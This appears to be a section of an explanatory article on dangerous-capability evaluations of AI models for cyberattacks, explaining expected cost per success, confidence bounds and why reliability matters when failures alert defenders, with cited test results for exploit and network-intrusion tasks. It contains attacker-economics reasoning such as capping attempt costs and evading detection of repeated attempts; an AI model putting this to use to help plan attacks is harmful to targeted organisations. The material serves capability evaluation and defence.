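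But this objection applies to the whole suite, and averaging the results doesn't make the tests more realistic. The difference between test and real conditions can also be smaller than it looks. When OpenAI tested Astra against a browser, the model produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took 12 more hours. It would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the first success as unrealistic.

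### The cost of a success

A task doesn't have to be reliably solved to be dangerous. If an attacker can keep trying, a low success rate may only make the attack more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts at a task divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, this is

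$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Irregular reports results for a leading model on two of its hacking challenges. In one, the model has to exploit an incorrectly used encryption method, and in the other it has to move through a network and exploit a known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Expected cost per success | Approximate budget for a 95% chance of success |
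|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption flaw | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $670 |
| Movement through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $2,850 |

The last column is calculated from Irregular's figures. It is higher than the expected cost because an attacker who stopped after spending the expected cost would still have about a 37% chance of having failed every time. Many criminals could still afford either budget. Irregular argues that challenges with costs this low should count as practically solved.

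An attacker might pay much less than these figures. Successful attempts at the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts continue to the limit. If every success came before an attempt had cost $10, stopping each attempt at $10 would reduce the expected cost from $965 to about $240 or less.

However, the estimate is only as accurate as the success rate used to calculate it. If 4.16% means one success in 24 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success probability runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Prices also change, and a skilled attacker may have better tools than the evaluators did. Irregular recommends leaving a margin for such differences.

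The cost per success has to be calculated separately for each task. Suppose every attempt costs $4 and a suite of 50 tasks has an average success rate of 2%. Dividing $4 by 2% gives $200 per success. That figure is correct for every task if each one is solved in 2% of attempts. If one task is always solved and the other 49 never are, a success costs $4 on the first task and can't be obtained on the others with any number of attempts.

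If a model never solves a task, the strength of the evidence that it can't depends on how much was spent on trying. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that evaluators abandoned after $2. After many failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is about three divided by the number of attempts, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without success would therefore support a claim that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average, while an attempt or two costing $2 in total would support almost no claim about the model's ability.

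Low success rates also matter because further training may raise them. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model solved it at least once in ten attempts, because it expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved. The rule would still have missed some models with that success rate, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all ten 35% of the time.

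### When failure has consequences

Cost matters most when attackers can choose among many targets and failure has no consequences for them. Other attackers have a specific target, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lead them to close the route. These attackers need to succeed within a few attempts, so reliability matters more than cost.

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of ending the operation, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventually succeeding is

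$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

| Success probability per attempt | No failure ends the operation | 1% of failures end it | 10% of failures end it | Every failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 100% | 63% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 90% |

If failure carries no risk and the budget is unlimited, even a model with a 1.7% success rate can keep trying until it succeeds. If each failure has a one in ten chance of ending the operation, that model will probably fail, while a model with a 90% success rate is barely affected.

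When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on flaws in web applications, it reported the average success rate over three attempts instead of whether any attempt succeeded. It did so because consistency affects both the cost of an attack and the chance of evading systems that look for repeated attempts.

A less reliable model could still be a threat on networks where an attacker can fail several times before anyone notices. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small company networks with weak security, little monitoring and slow responses, once the attacker already had access.
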